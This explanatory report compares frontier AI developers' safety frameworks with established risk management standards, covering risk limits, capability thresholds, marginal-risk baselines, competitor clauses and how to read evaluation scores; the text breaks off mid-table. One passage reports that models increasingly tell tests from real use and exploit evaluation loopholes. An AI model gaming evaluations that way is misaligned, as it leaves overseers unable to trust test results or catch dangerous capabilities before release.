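# Whether frontier AI safety practices can undermine established risk management, and how

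## What established risk management requires and what frontier AI developers do

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Since 2023 they have managed the most serious dangers of these models with practices they largely devised themselves. They set capability levels that require stronger safeguards, test new models against those levels, have people attack the safeguards, and release models in stages. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine rely on an older process, in which someone first decides how much risk is acceptable and the manufacturer or operator must then show that the product stays within that limit. Critics argue that the newer practices weaken this process by giving false assurance, replacing stronger steps, or drawing effort away from other dangers.

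ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC Guide 51 set out most of the older process. ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization, is a general guide for any organisation and any kind of risk. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which covers lost profit as well as lost lives. Guide 51 is for people who write product safety standards, and it defines risk more narrowly, as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. ISO 14971, the standard for makers of medical devices, defines risk the same way. Guide 51's definition is the useful one for a question about public safety.

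### One product, step by step

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides the work set out in risk management standards into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, with monitoring alongside them.

In planning, the maker writes down what the pump is for, who will use it and where, and what misuse it can reasonably foresee, such as a tired nurse typing 50 instead of 5.0. It sets safety goals; a typical one is that no single failure shall cause loss of life. It also sets a risk acceptance criterion, a limit on how much risk it may accept. It must set this limit before seeing the results, because otherwise it could choose a limit just above whatever risk it finds.

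Identification is a search for ways the pump could hurt someone. Engineers use methods that keep the search from depending on who takes part. In a hazard and operability study, a team applies a fixed set of guide words to each parameter of the machine (no flow, more flow, less flow) and asks what could cause each deviation and what would follow. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers examine each element of the machine and ask how it could fail. They record the findings in a risk register, together with the assumptions and methods behind them.

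During risk analysis, the maker estimates the severity and likelihood of every entry in the register. A fault tree works back from an overdose to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and an event tree works forward from one failure to its possible outcomes. Under ISO 14971, the maker may reuse the analysis of a similar pump only after systematically evaluating what effects the differences between the two pumps could have.

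Evaluation compares these estimates with the limit. Many safety regimes have two limits with a band between them. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant-year counts as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator has to bring the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This means it must keep adding protection until the next improvement would cost far more than the added safety is worth. The operator therefore has to show why any risk inside the band could not reasonably be lower.

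If the risk is too high, the maker reduces it, following the order of preference in Guide 51. Inherently safe design comes first, such as a pump reservoir too small to hold a lethal dose. Guards and protective devices come next, such as a valve that shuts when the flow is too fast. Information for the user, such as a warning label, comes last. Guide 51 uses this order because a property of the product itself is likely to keep working, while guards can fail or be bypassed and people may not read labels. A maker who could have used a smaller reservoir but only added an accurate label has not followed the order. The maker then evaluates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, and repeats the process until that risk is acceptable or the maker gives up on selling the pump.

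Once the pump is in hospitals, the maker compares the injuries that occur with the ones it predicted and corrects the analysis. Top management is accountable for the whole process, and a separate body oversees it.

This process can sound stronger than it is. ISO 31000 leaves the choice of criteria to the organisation, and its permitted responses include keeping a risk "by informed decision" and increasing it to pursue an opportunity. Much of aviation's rigour comes from outside this process, because the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the aircraft companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

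### The same steps in a frontier safety framework

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. The idea came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was still called ARC Evals in 2023. It used the term "responsible scaling policies", where scaling means training ever larger and more capable models. *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices* says such a policy specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protective measures, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue deploying or scaling until those measures improve.

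Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety policy in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to writing one, and four more did so later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

Planning in a frontier safety framework is thin compared with the pump maker's, because a general-purpose model has no single intended use to write down. Instead of the pump maker's risk acceptance criterion, most developers have capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that require stronger safeguards or a halt once reached. In the version of its framework that METR surveyed, Anthropic had set one threshold at the point where a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear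 weapons. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, so the threshold measures marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline. Neither threshold includes a probability or a number of deaths.

Frontier AI developers mostly identify risks by starting from a ready-made list. METR found that the most common entries are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), the fullest comparison of frameworks with standards, covers documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. It reports that OpenAI adds a risk to its list only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Under these criteria, a danger that nobody can yet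 measure may be dropped before the analysis begins, whereas ISO 31000 includes the limits of one's knowledge among the things to record when identifying risks.

To analyze risk, developers rely on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. Microsoft and some others begin with leading indicators that take few resources to measure, and test in depth only if the results warrant it. The developer then compares the result with the threshold. The standards use "risk evaluation" for this comparison and never for the test, which often causes confusion between the two professions. Meta ties the outcome to three options: stop development, withhold the model, or release it. For each threshold, Anthropic specifies safeguards that must be in place.

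Safeguards include training a model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, protecting its weights (the learned numbers that make it up) from theft, and releasing it in stages. Developers usually sort these into deployment and security measures. Guide 51's order would sort them differently. *Open Problems* places the filtering of training data closest to safe design, because it aims to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. By the same logic, a program that monitors conversations is a guard, and a published document on a model's limits is a label. Some frameworks also address residual risk. Meta assesses it before release, and Microsoft weighs it against the model's benefits.

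METR's table shows that some of the twelve frameworks lack parts a reader might take for granted. All twelve contain safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates, and eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment, and eight have conditions for halting development. Seven commit the developer to testing that draws out a model's full abilities, without which a test can underestimate what the model can do.

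### The charge

A month after the first framework appeared, Siméon Campos, who had been working on AI standards in European and international committees, criticized the whole idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023). He compared passages of ISO 31000 with the principles of ARC Evals and identified what he considered the worst failures. The policies contain no limit expressed as a likelihood of harm and no procedure for making the list of risks complete. Some also allow for what he called a "white knight clause", which lets a company exceed its own limits if it believes that less careful rivals would otherwise get ahead.

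He thought capability tests were useful for monitoring risks that had already been identified and estimated, but objected to using them in place of the estimate. One proposed threshold was whether a model could help most people with a life sciences degree build a biological weapon. He asked whether a model that could help only a tenth of them would be acceptable, which nobody can answer without a criterion stated in terms of harm.

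The essay's comparison of texts is stronger evidence than its numbers. Anyone can check the comparison, and the main finding, that thresholds don't specify likelihood, recurs in the later academic work. For the numbers, Campos reports that forecasters and safety researchers around him put the yearly chance of extinction from a model at Anthropic's third safety level at several times above one per cent, in some cases up to five. These are guesses from acquaintances, collected without sampling or a published method, and Campos himself recommends a proper panel chosen by an independent body. He also concedes that specialists from the medical-device industry regard ISO 31000 and its AI adaptation as extremely weak, which his title obscures.

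*Open Problems*, a research paper, makes the same charge in milder words. According to its abstract, frontier safety practices are "often misaligned with, or may undermine, established risk management frameworks". Ziosi and colleagues list what remains unresolved at each step and who could work on it, but deliberately propose no solutions. They sort the problems by type. Some arise because scientists do not agree, for example on how to keep tests valid as models grow more capable. Others are shortcomings in implementation, where people know broadly what to do but fail to do it, such as getting developers to plan for foreseeable misuse. The type most relevant to the charge is "misalignment with or challenges to" established risk management, which includes how to tie acceptance criteria to actual harms.

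A count of the entries gives 39 problems, of which 18, just under half, fall into that class.

| Step | Misalignment or challenge | Implementation | Lack of consensus | No type shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Identification | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Analysis | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Evaluation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mitigation | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 12 | 8 | 1 |

The label applied to the 18 covers both developers' departures from established practice and difficulties that the technology creates whatever developers do, so not all 18 are cases of damage. Developers depart from established practice when they use a capability threshold where a pump maker would state a tolerable level of harm. The technology itself makes established methods harder to apply when a model passes through a long supply chain into hundreds of products and nobody can say where the system ends.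 The classification also doesn't reflect how serious a problem is. The paper places marginal risk with a shifting baseline under implementation, yet warns that it could let the absolute danger rise unnoticed while fostering a false sense of safety, which is about as clear an example of undermining as the paper contains.

The evidence for the word "undermine" is also weaker than its place in the abstract suggests. *Open Problems* is a literature review and does not compare developers before and after they adopted a framework. Its introduction repeats the claim and cites two sources. One is Koessler and Schuett's July 2023 review of risk assessment techniques from other industries, which came out two months before the first framework.

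Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) are more reserved in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of research with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. They treat the frameworks as an expansion of industry's commitments to safety governance, and add that most risk management initiatives remain voluntary while a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into legal requirements. Their sharper warning concerns testing. It has become more common for models to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice before release. That is a reason to doubt what a test result supports. It does not by itself show that developers would manage risk better without frameworks. (The blunter remark that global risk management frameworks are "still immature" comes from a foreword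 by an Indian minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw.)

### Being different and doing damage

Frontier AI developers' safety practices fall short of established risk management standards, but they are much better than no safety practices. They do harm if risk management professionals abandon established methods to adopt them, if people stay exposed to a danger because they trust these practices to protect them, or if governments cancel stronger protections because developers seem to be coping.

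Frontier safety practices can undermine risk management in the same ways. A practice may replace a stronger step, create false assurance (confidence in safety that the evidence does not support), or take resources or authority that other risk work or outside rules would otherwise have had. Comparing a practice with the text of ISO 31000 shows only that it differs from the standard. Showing any of these harms requires comparing the practice with what the developer did before, or with what the developer or its regulator would otherwise have done.

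Campos's own statement that no AI lab had implemented the existing risk assessment frameworks weakens the claim of replacement. If he is right, the first responsible scaling policies did not displace a fuller process inside the companies, and a partial test was a gain over no test. Something may still have been lost later, because a company might have adopted a proper standard in 2025 if it had not already had a framework to point to. But that claim is counterfactual and needs its own evidence, such as internal plans that a company dropped or a method it used for other products but not for its models.

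False assurance differs because it can do harm even where there would otherwise have been no test. A board with no test results knows that it doesn't know the risks and may hold a model back, but a clean result from a weak test may lead it to release the model. A weak test that changes no decision does little harm beyond wasting money, so an auditor who suspects false assurance should ask what the board would have done without the result and whether the result justified the change.

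The early dispute over authority was narrower than its tone suggested. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped refine the idea of responsible scaling policies, defended it in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He argued that even preliminary policies such as Anthropic's meaningfully reduce risk, because they create urgency around protective measures and make a pause more likely if the measures come too slowly. He also wrote that voluntary policies are no substitute for regulation. Campos agreed, but feared that companies would push the weak version of the policies and that policymakers, unable to tell it from a strong one, would write it into law. The two men thus disagreed mainly about how governments would react, which a comparison with ISO 31000 cannot settle.

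The older standards may also not be the right measure. Standards bodies published AI versions in 2023, ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management and ISO/IEC 42001 on management systems, but wrote them with narrow, single-task systems in mind. ISO/IEC 23894 contains little about securing model weights or filtering misuse. ISO reviews its standards every five years, which is a long time in this field.

In their 2025 comparison, Ziosi and colleagues find gaps in both the developers' frameworks and the general standards. The frameworks include early indicators that trigger deeper testing, channels for reporting serious incidents, stress tests by outsiders, and staged release, which the general standards lack or barely cover. The standards spell out what the frameworks leave implicit, above all a definition of risk, the reasons for setting each threshold where it is, and a way to estimate likelihood and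 severity from a test result. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that each could strengthen the other, and they recommend that future standards for frontier AI combine the two.

That conclusion rests on published documents. The comparison notes several times that a developer may do internally what its framework leaves out, so a gap in the framework is a reason to ask the company for its records, not proof that the work is missing. The conclusion also comes less from a rival camp than one might expect. Ziosi, Gealy and Plueckebaum helped write both the comparison and *Open Problems*, and Siméon Campos co-wrote the comparison two years after his essay.

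## Setting the limit of acceptable risk

Someone must decide how much risk is acceptable before anyone can judge whether a test result is good or bad. In older industries, a regulator usually sets this limit as a number. American aviation rules require that failures which "would prevent continued safe flight and landing" occur less than once in a billion flight-hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) translates this into one catastrophe in 114,155 years of non-stop flying by a single aircraft. Britain's two limits for nuclear plants are also numerical.

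A limit on acceptable risk has to specify a probability, which harm counts, over what period, and to whom. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, found that these choices vary a good deal across industries. American nuclear regulators consider people within one mile of a plant when they assess individual risk, and people within 50 miles when they assess risk to the population. The number of dangers under one limit matters too. The American space industry used to have a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers in a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast), then replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million, close to the previous total of 90 in a million. Likewise, an AI developer that sets separate limits for biological, chemical and cyber risk accepts the sum of the three, even if it has never calculated that sum.

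Safety integrity levels translate a limit on acceptable risk into a requirement for the safeguards. They classify a protective system by how often it fails when it is needed. According to a table in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), a level 1 system fails between one time in ten and one in a hundred, and a level 4 system between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. The limit and the danger the plant would pose without protection determine which level it needs. Suppose a chemical reactor would dangerously overheat once a year without an automatic shutdown, and the regulator tolerates one such accident in 5,000 years. The shutdown system has to cut the risk by a factor of 5,000, so the plant needs level 3, which covers factors from 1,000 to 10,000.

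The limits are less scientific than they look. Koessler and colleagues report that the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million in some industries and countries to one in a hundred billion in others. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from elsewhere, and few calculated them from costs and benefits. A copied numerical limit is still useful because it is set before the results come in, and outsiders can see and challenge it.

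### Thresholds written as abilities

Developers' thresholds mostly describe what a model can do. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the cyberattack thresholds from frameworks in force around the end of 2025. In the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches "High" when it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It can reach "Critical", the next level, by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which the company has since replaced, described an ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks".

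Some thresholds come closer to a statement of risk. Google's is met when a model helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is likelihood multiplied by severity, but Google gives no figure for either. Magic, a smaller developer, does use numbers. One of its conditions is that the model makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to discover unknown flaws or break critical infrastructure. Meta starts from outcomes, such as a fully automated break-in to a corporate network that follows best security practice, and works back to the abilities an attacker would need.

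None of these passages gives an annual probability of harm. Most also depend on words like "significantly" and "sufficient", which careful readers can interpret differently. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, collects such complaints, including that observers could reasonably disagree about what "meaningfully improved assistance" meant in OpenAI's first framework. A regulator also cannot easily compare one company's "critical" risk tier with another's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers define their risk tiers differently, test at different intervals, and leave different safety margins between a test result and the threshold.

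Developers have a reasonable answer to part of this criticism. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains that most frameworks have two thresholds in sequence. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The first threshold, for capability, signals only that a model could enable extreme harm if it had no further safeguards. The developer then decides whether the model is acceptable with its safeguards in place, and can consider how well they work and how resilient society is. On this account, the second threshold sets the risk limit, so critics are wrong to fault the capability threshold for not doing so.

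OpenAI and Amazon state the limit of acceptable risk in vague terms. OpenAI asks whether "safeguards sufficiently minimize the associated risk", and Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate the risks". A company answers these questions when it has a finished model, a launch date and test results. If it has not defined "sufficiently" beforehand, it can still define it at that point.

### What ability leaves out

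Koessler and colleagues call a model's abilities an imperfect proxy for risk, because the harm also depends on how many malicious people use the model, how capable and determined they are, and how well society has prepared.

Suppose a model gives an attacker a 1 in 100,000 chance of shutting down a hospital's computers on each attempt, and the regulator's limit is one expected shutdown every 20 years. In the first year attackers make 1,000 attempts, which corresponds to one expected shutdown every 100 years. The developer then cuts the price and puts the same model into a free app. Attempts rise to 20,000 a year, and the expected rate rises to one shutdown every five years, which is four times the limit.

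The risk is now four times the limit. It crossed the limit at 5,000 attempts a year, although the model never changed. If the developer repeats its capability tests, it gets the same scores and concludes that the model is still below its threshold.

The tests would miss other changes in the same way. An organised criminal group may succeed ten times as often as a teenager with the same model. The same shutdown does far more harm in a hospital without paper records than in one with them. Such omissions can also make a threshold too strict. Koessler and colleagues point out that a developer who considers whether an ability could cause harm, but not how likely it is to, may set a stricter threshold than necessary, because attackers may have no access to the model or defenders may have caught up.

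An auditor can check for this problem without estimating any risk. She can ask the developer how many users and attackers it assumed when it set the threshold, and what besides a new model would prompt a new assessment. If the developer can answer neither question, it will not reassess when its users double or when it cuts prices.

### Whether the numbers are good enough

Koessler and colleagues think risk limits are better in principle, but they recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds because nobody can yet estimate the risks well. Catastrophes are rare and there are few past incidents to count, so the estimates come from risk models and expert opinion. The relevant knowledge is also divided, since companies know what their AI models can do while governments know more about who might attack. Tests of a model's abilities are much less uncertain. They therefore propose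 that a company first define how much risk it would accept, use that limit to help set its capability thresholds, and then base its decisions mainly on those thresholds, with the risk limit as one input.

The hospital example illustrates their concern. Suppose the 1 in 100,000 is an expert guess that could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. With 20,000 attempts, the expected number of shutdowns could be anywhere from 0.02 a year, which is within the limit of 0.05, to 2 a year, which is forty times the limit. A board that reads only "0.2" in a report would think the estimate was far more precise than it is. A company held to the limit also has an incentive to choose an expert who guesses one in a million, and the calculation then gives the company's preferred answer what Koessler and colleagues call "an added veneer of plausibility". They suggest that a regulator check the estimates,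 or that different assessors each judge one step of an attack without seeing the rest.

A numerical limit applied mechanically to poor estimates could also create false assurance, but leaving out the number does not remove the uncertainty. A developer that chooses a capability threshold has already assumed something about how many people will misuse the model and how often they will succeed. If it writes down these assumptions, others can correct them. It is also often easier to estimate how much a risk has changed than how large it is. If new attackers are about as skilled as the old ones, twenty times as many attempts means twenty times as many expected shutdowns, whether the success rate is one in a million or one in ten thousand.

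Koessler and colleagues' argument therefore supports capability thresholds derived from a stated level of risk, but gives much less support to thresholds set without one. Writing in early 2025, Campos and colleagues found no AI developer that explicitly set a risk tolerance, their term for a risk acceptance criterion. In their view, each developer sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and most outsiders cannot tell what it is.

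### Pairing abilities with safeguards

Campos and colleagues, most of them at the French non-profit SaferAI, designed a way to make the derivation explicit. It starts with a risk tolerance. The developer then chooses key risk indicators, which are measurable signs of danger such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, and key control indicators, which measure how well the safeguards work. The developer pairs them so that when a risk indicator reaches a certain value, its control indicator must reach a set value of its own. A model of how an attack unfolds, with a probability for each step, connects each pair to the tolerance. Fixing any two of the tolerance, the risk indicator value and the control indicator value therefore determines the third.

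In the hospital example, the tolerance is 0.05 shutdowns a year and the model would cause 0.2 without safeguards, so the safeguards must stop at least three quarters of attempts. If attempts rise to 50,000 a year, the unprotected model would cause 0.5 shutdowns and the safeguards must stop at least nine tenths. This gives the developer a target that gets stricter as misuse increases, which a capability threshold alone cannot provide. However, the target is only as good as the risk model used to calculate it, because a filter that blocks three in four attempts achieves little if the same attackers each try four times.

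*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives an invented example that uses a real test, a set of cybersecurity tasks called Cybench. If a model solves 60 per cent of the tasks, the developer must protect the model's weights at security level 3 to keep the yearly risk of roughly $500 million in economic damage below 1 per cent. To work out what a test score means for the real world, Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts in several rounds. The experts might judge, for example, which task a model would have to complete before a criminal group's chance of getting malicious software into a large American company rose by ten percentage points. The developer would also watch for signs outside the model, such as growing use of AI in cybercrime, which would catch the rise in attempts in the hospital example. If the developer cannot reach the required safeguard level, it must pause development.

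Its authors do not claim that this design already works. They call the Cybench figures fictional and concede in a footnote that linking abilities to risks in numbers "remains challenging". They add that few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so in practice a developer can mostly control how capable its models are and has to take the safeguards as given. Their approach has nevertheless begun to be used as a standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) expects a framework to define the maximum risk that a developer will accept and to express it through the same two kinds of indicator. Jackson and colleagues have gone furthest in linking abilities to risks in numbers. They propose Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked causes in which new evidence about one cause updates the estimates of the others, and try the method on phishing, which is fraud by deceptive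 messages. They deliberately do not propose a definitive threshold.

The choice of number would still matter more than the method. Campos and colleagues offer "No more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure, only to illustrate how to phrase a tolerance when severity is hard to quantify. A risk of 10 per cent a year comes to about 65 per cent over a decade, so a company could adopt that limit, pair every indicator correctly, and still accept a risk that the public would reject.

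### Who chooses the limit

Campos and colleagues say that regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratically legitimate process, and Koessler and colleagues also consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set it. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, go further and argue that AI developers have taken this decision away from the public.

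Khlaaf and Myers West base their argument on the work of Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who pioneered the numerical analysis of risk during the Cold War. Starr separated measuring a risk from deciding whether to accept it. In a democracy, he thought, the engineer's role ends with the measurement, because the decision depends on public values, and a society in which experts also make the decision is moving towards autocracy. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that nobody has made this decision for AI, and that companies and AI safety organisations have instead set their own limits, which they justify by citing an arms race with China and speculative threats to human existence.

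Khlaaf and Myers West call the second part of the charge "safety revisionism". They say developers use the vocabulary of safety engineering but change its meaning. In engineering, safety means that a system does not harm people or its surroundings in a particular use. AI developers use the word for whether a model follows human intentions, or for whether dangerous abilities might spread. A safety case is traditionally an argument, with evidence, that a system meets a limit somebody has already set. Khlaaf and Myers West quote Google DeepMind's framework, which refers to "a robustness target set based on a safety case", so the safety case helps to set the limit. They fear that officials who know the older meanings will hear these terms and believe a system has passed tests that nobody has carried out.

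The criticism of terminology is well founded, because the definitions differ in a way that matters. If the same argument sets the target and shows that the model meets it, the model is never judged by an independent standard. Khlaaf and Myers West are also right that developers currently choose the limit. Even the Frontier Model Forum writes that "the ultimate determination of acceptable risk-benefit tradeoffs requires inclusive public discourse", but its members have set limits without waiting for that discourse.

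The evidence for harm is much narrower and comes mainly from military uses. Khlaaf and Myers West describe a US Defense Department task force that was meant to work out how to evaluate general-purpose models but, in their account, tested broad capabilities instead of following established military practice. They also describe the Israeli army's use of such models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza, despite evidence of poor accuracy in Arabic. If the reports are accurate, armies deployed systems they had not tested properly for the purpose. But armies made those decisions, and a frontier safety framework mostly addresses whether outsiders could misuse a model or whether it could escape control. Khlaaf and Myers West do not identify an official who approved a system because a developer had called something a safety case. Their warning that low military standards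 will spread to power grids and policing is plausible, because military and civilian standards do influence each other, but it is a prediction.

Their history also oversimplifies the record. They write that American safety limits came largely from broad democratic deliberation, yet they quote Starr recommending an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people. An engineer proposed a number, and institutions then debated it. Developers could do the same today, and the fair criticism of them is that most have not proposed a number. The charge also does not fit everyone it names. SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, asks for a limit set by a public authority, as Khlaaf and Myers West do.

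Even if a regulator steps in, there is still disagreement about whether anyone can assess the safety of a general-purpose model in the abstract. Khlaaf and Myers West believe nobody can, and compare this to aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. A hospital or an army can be required to justify its own use of a model, but a criminal will not write a safety case. Somebody therefore has to judge the risk of misuse when the developer decides whether to release the model, and only the developer or its regulator can do that.

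### Measuring risk against a moving baseline

Without a public limit, developers usually look at marginal risk, which is how much worse their model makes things. This is reasonable because a company deciding whether to release a model controls only the difference that the release makes. If libraries already hold instructions for making a poison, a model that repeats them adds little danger. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper from the British research centre GovAI, calls the approach generally sensible. Koessler and colleagues also prefer it for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, but not for entirely new ones. They add that the increase should be measured in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

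Everything then depends on the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum described these in June 2025:

| Developer | What it compares a model with |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The world of 2023, for the first assessment before safeguards |
| Microsoft | Tools and information currently available, including models anyone can download |
| Meta | Existing tools and resources, including other frontier models |
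| Amazon | Other publicly available research and existing tools |
| Google | For security levels, other widely available models that have not demonstrably contributed to severe harm |
| OpenAI | For safeguards, rivals' released models with similar abilities |

OpenAI is included here only for its rule on safeguards. Its "High" threshold for biology uses a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, so one framework can contain both fixed and moving baselines. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, an analysis of developers' policies, separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that the policies do not consistently specify which baseline they use, and it examines the risks of moving from the first to the second.

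The main problem with limiting each model's risk relative to the previous model is that risk can drift upward. Suppose each new model may be up to 10 per cent riskier than the one before, and the industry releases eight in turn, each raising the risk by the full 10 per cent. All eight pass, but the risk ends up at 2.14 times its original level. If the same limit applied to the original level, the second release would already fail, with an increase of 21 per cent. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep" and acknowledges that many small increases, none of which crosses a threshold, can add up to a large one.

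The 10 per cent figure is hypothetical, and drift is not inevitable. Defences may improve between releases, and a new model may take users from an older one without increasing the total. A relative standard can work well. European railway engineers have long had a rule that a new transport system must be at least as safe overall as the comparable system already in service. Because this rule permits no increase in risk, there is nothing to compound. A new railway system also usually replaces one with a known accident record, whereas a new AI model joins others already on the market, and nobody has a reliable figure for the danger they pose.

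A small marginal risk can be a sign that the total risk is already very high. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* calls the concept an excuse and compares developers to a laboratory that works on dangerous viruses with such poor security that it has a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic. Other laboratories' carelessness would hardly excuse it. A commenter objects that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so one developer's marginal share should still be a third to a tenth of the total. The reply gives an extreme example of three developers with an independent chance of 80 per cent each. If that is the chance of causing a catastrophe, two of them together make one 96 per cent likely, and the third raises the probability to 99.2 per cent. The third developer's marginal risk is 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total, although on its own it would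 be as dangerous as either of the others.

### When a rival releases a riskier model

The Frontier Model Forum reported in 2025 that OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust the safeguards it requires if another company has verifiably released a system with similar abilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's. Anthropic's framework at the time had a similar provision and also committed the company to push for regulation.

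The case for the clause is that attackers will use the least protected model they can find. If a rival already offers one, strict safeguards at OpenAI inconvenience honest users and stop few attackers. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a fixed standard could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. This concern is partly commercial, but it is also about safety if the careful company would otherwise lose its influence. The conditions also make OpenAI's clause considerably stricter than the "white knight clause" that Siméon Campos criticized in 2023, which required only a belief that rivals were less careful.

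But the argument holds only if the two models are interchangeable. If OpenAI's is cheaper, easier to use or better known, weaker safeguards will give attackers something they did not have. The rival may also repair or withdraw its model a month later, removing the reason for the adjustment. A regulator could require that the adjustment expire in that case. Because the comparison is with what others have released, the most careless company can lower the standard for everyone who has such a clause. Koessler and colleagues worried in 2024 about a version of this problem in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

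The condition about overall risk could prevent most of this, depending on the starting point for the comparison. In the hospital example, suppose that all models together cause an expected 0.03 shutdowns a year. A rival's unprotected model raises this to 0.048, and a second developer then relaxes its own safeguards, which adds 0.003. The second developer could call this increase not meaningful, because it is only about 6 per cent of the risk after the rival's release, but the total is now 0.051, which is over the limit of 0.05. An auditor checking the decision would need the developer's estimates of overall risk before the rival's release, after it, and after the change in safeguards, but developers consider these estimates too unreliable to use as a limit.

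## Reading the results of capability evaluations

Developers who do not trust estimates of overall risk fall back on capability evaluations. These produce a score, such as 34 tasks solved out of 50. Their frameworks depend on a different question, such as whether the model could meaningfully help a novice make a weapon. Someone has to infer the answer from the score, and that inference can be wrong in many ways.

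### From a score to a statement

Nobody can test directly whether a model would help a terrorist, so the developer picks tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability. It then tries to bring out the ability with prompts, tools and repeated attempts, a step evaluators call elicitation. It scores the answers and compares the total with a cut-off or with the results of human experts. Finally, it judges whether the model has reached the threshold. An error at any step carries through to the final statement, where readers can no longer see it.

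The last step, from test results to a conclusion about risk, can be very loose. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* reviews the four biology tests that OpenAI reported for o3, a 2025 model. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI described it as reaching saturation, the point at which a test becomes too easy to tell strong models apart. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI still concluded that its models did not meaningfully help novices create biological threats, although it called them "on the cusp" of doing so. The conclusion may have been right, since answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. But OpenAI did not explain what scores would have led it to the opposite conclusion, so a reader cannot tell whether the tests affected its decision.

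OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that the company is "treating" three new models as High in cybersecurity and biology, and that none of them reaches High in AI self-improvement. By "treating" the models as High, OpenAI commits itself to the safeguards without claiming that the models have the ability. The statement about self-improvement, however, claims that an ability is absent, so OpenAI needs tests that would probably have revealed the ability if the models had it. Not observing the ability is much weaker evidence without such tests.

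### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a developer thinks, before testing, that there is a 30 per cent chance that its model has a dangerous ability, and that its test clears 95 per cent of harmless models. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 would be dangerous and 700 harmless, and the test would clear 665 of the harmless ones. How much the developer should change its estimate after a clean result depends on how many of the 300 dangerous models the test would also clear.

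| Dangerous models the test catches | Dangerous models it clears | All models it clears | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 695 | 4% |
| 60% | 120 | 785 | 15% |
| 20% | 240 | 905 | 27% |

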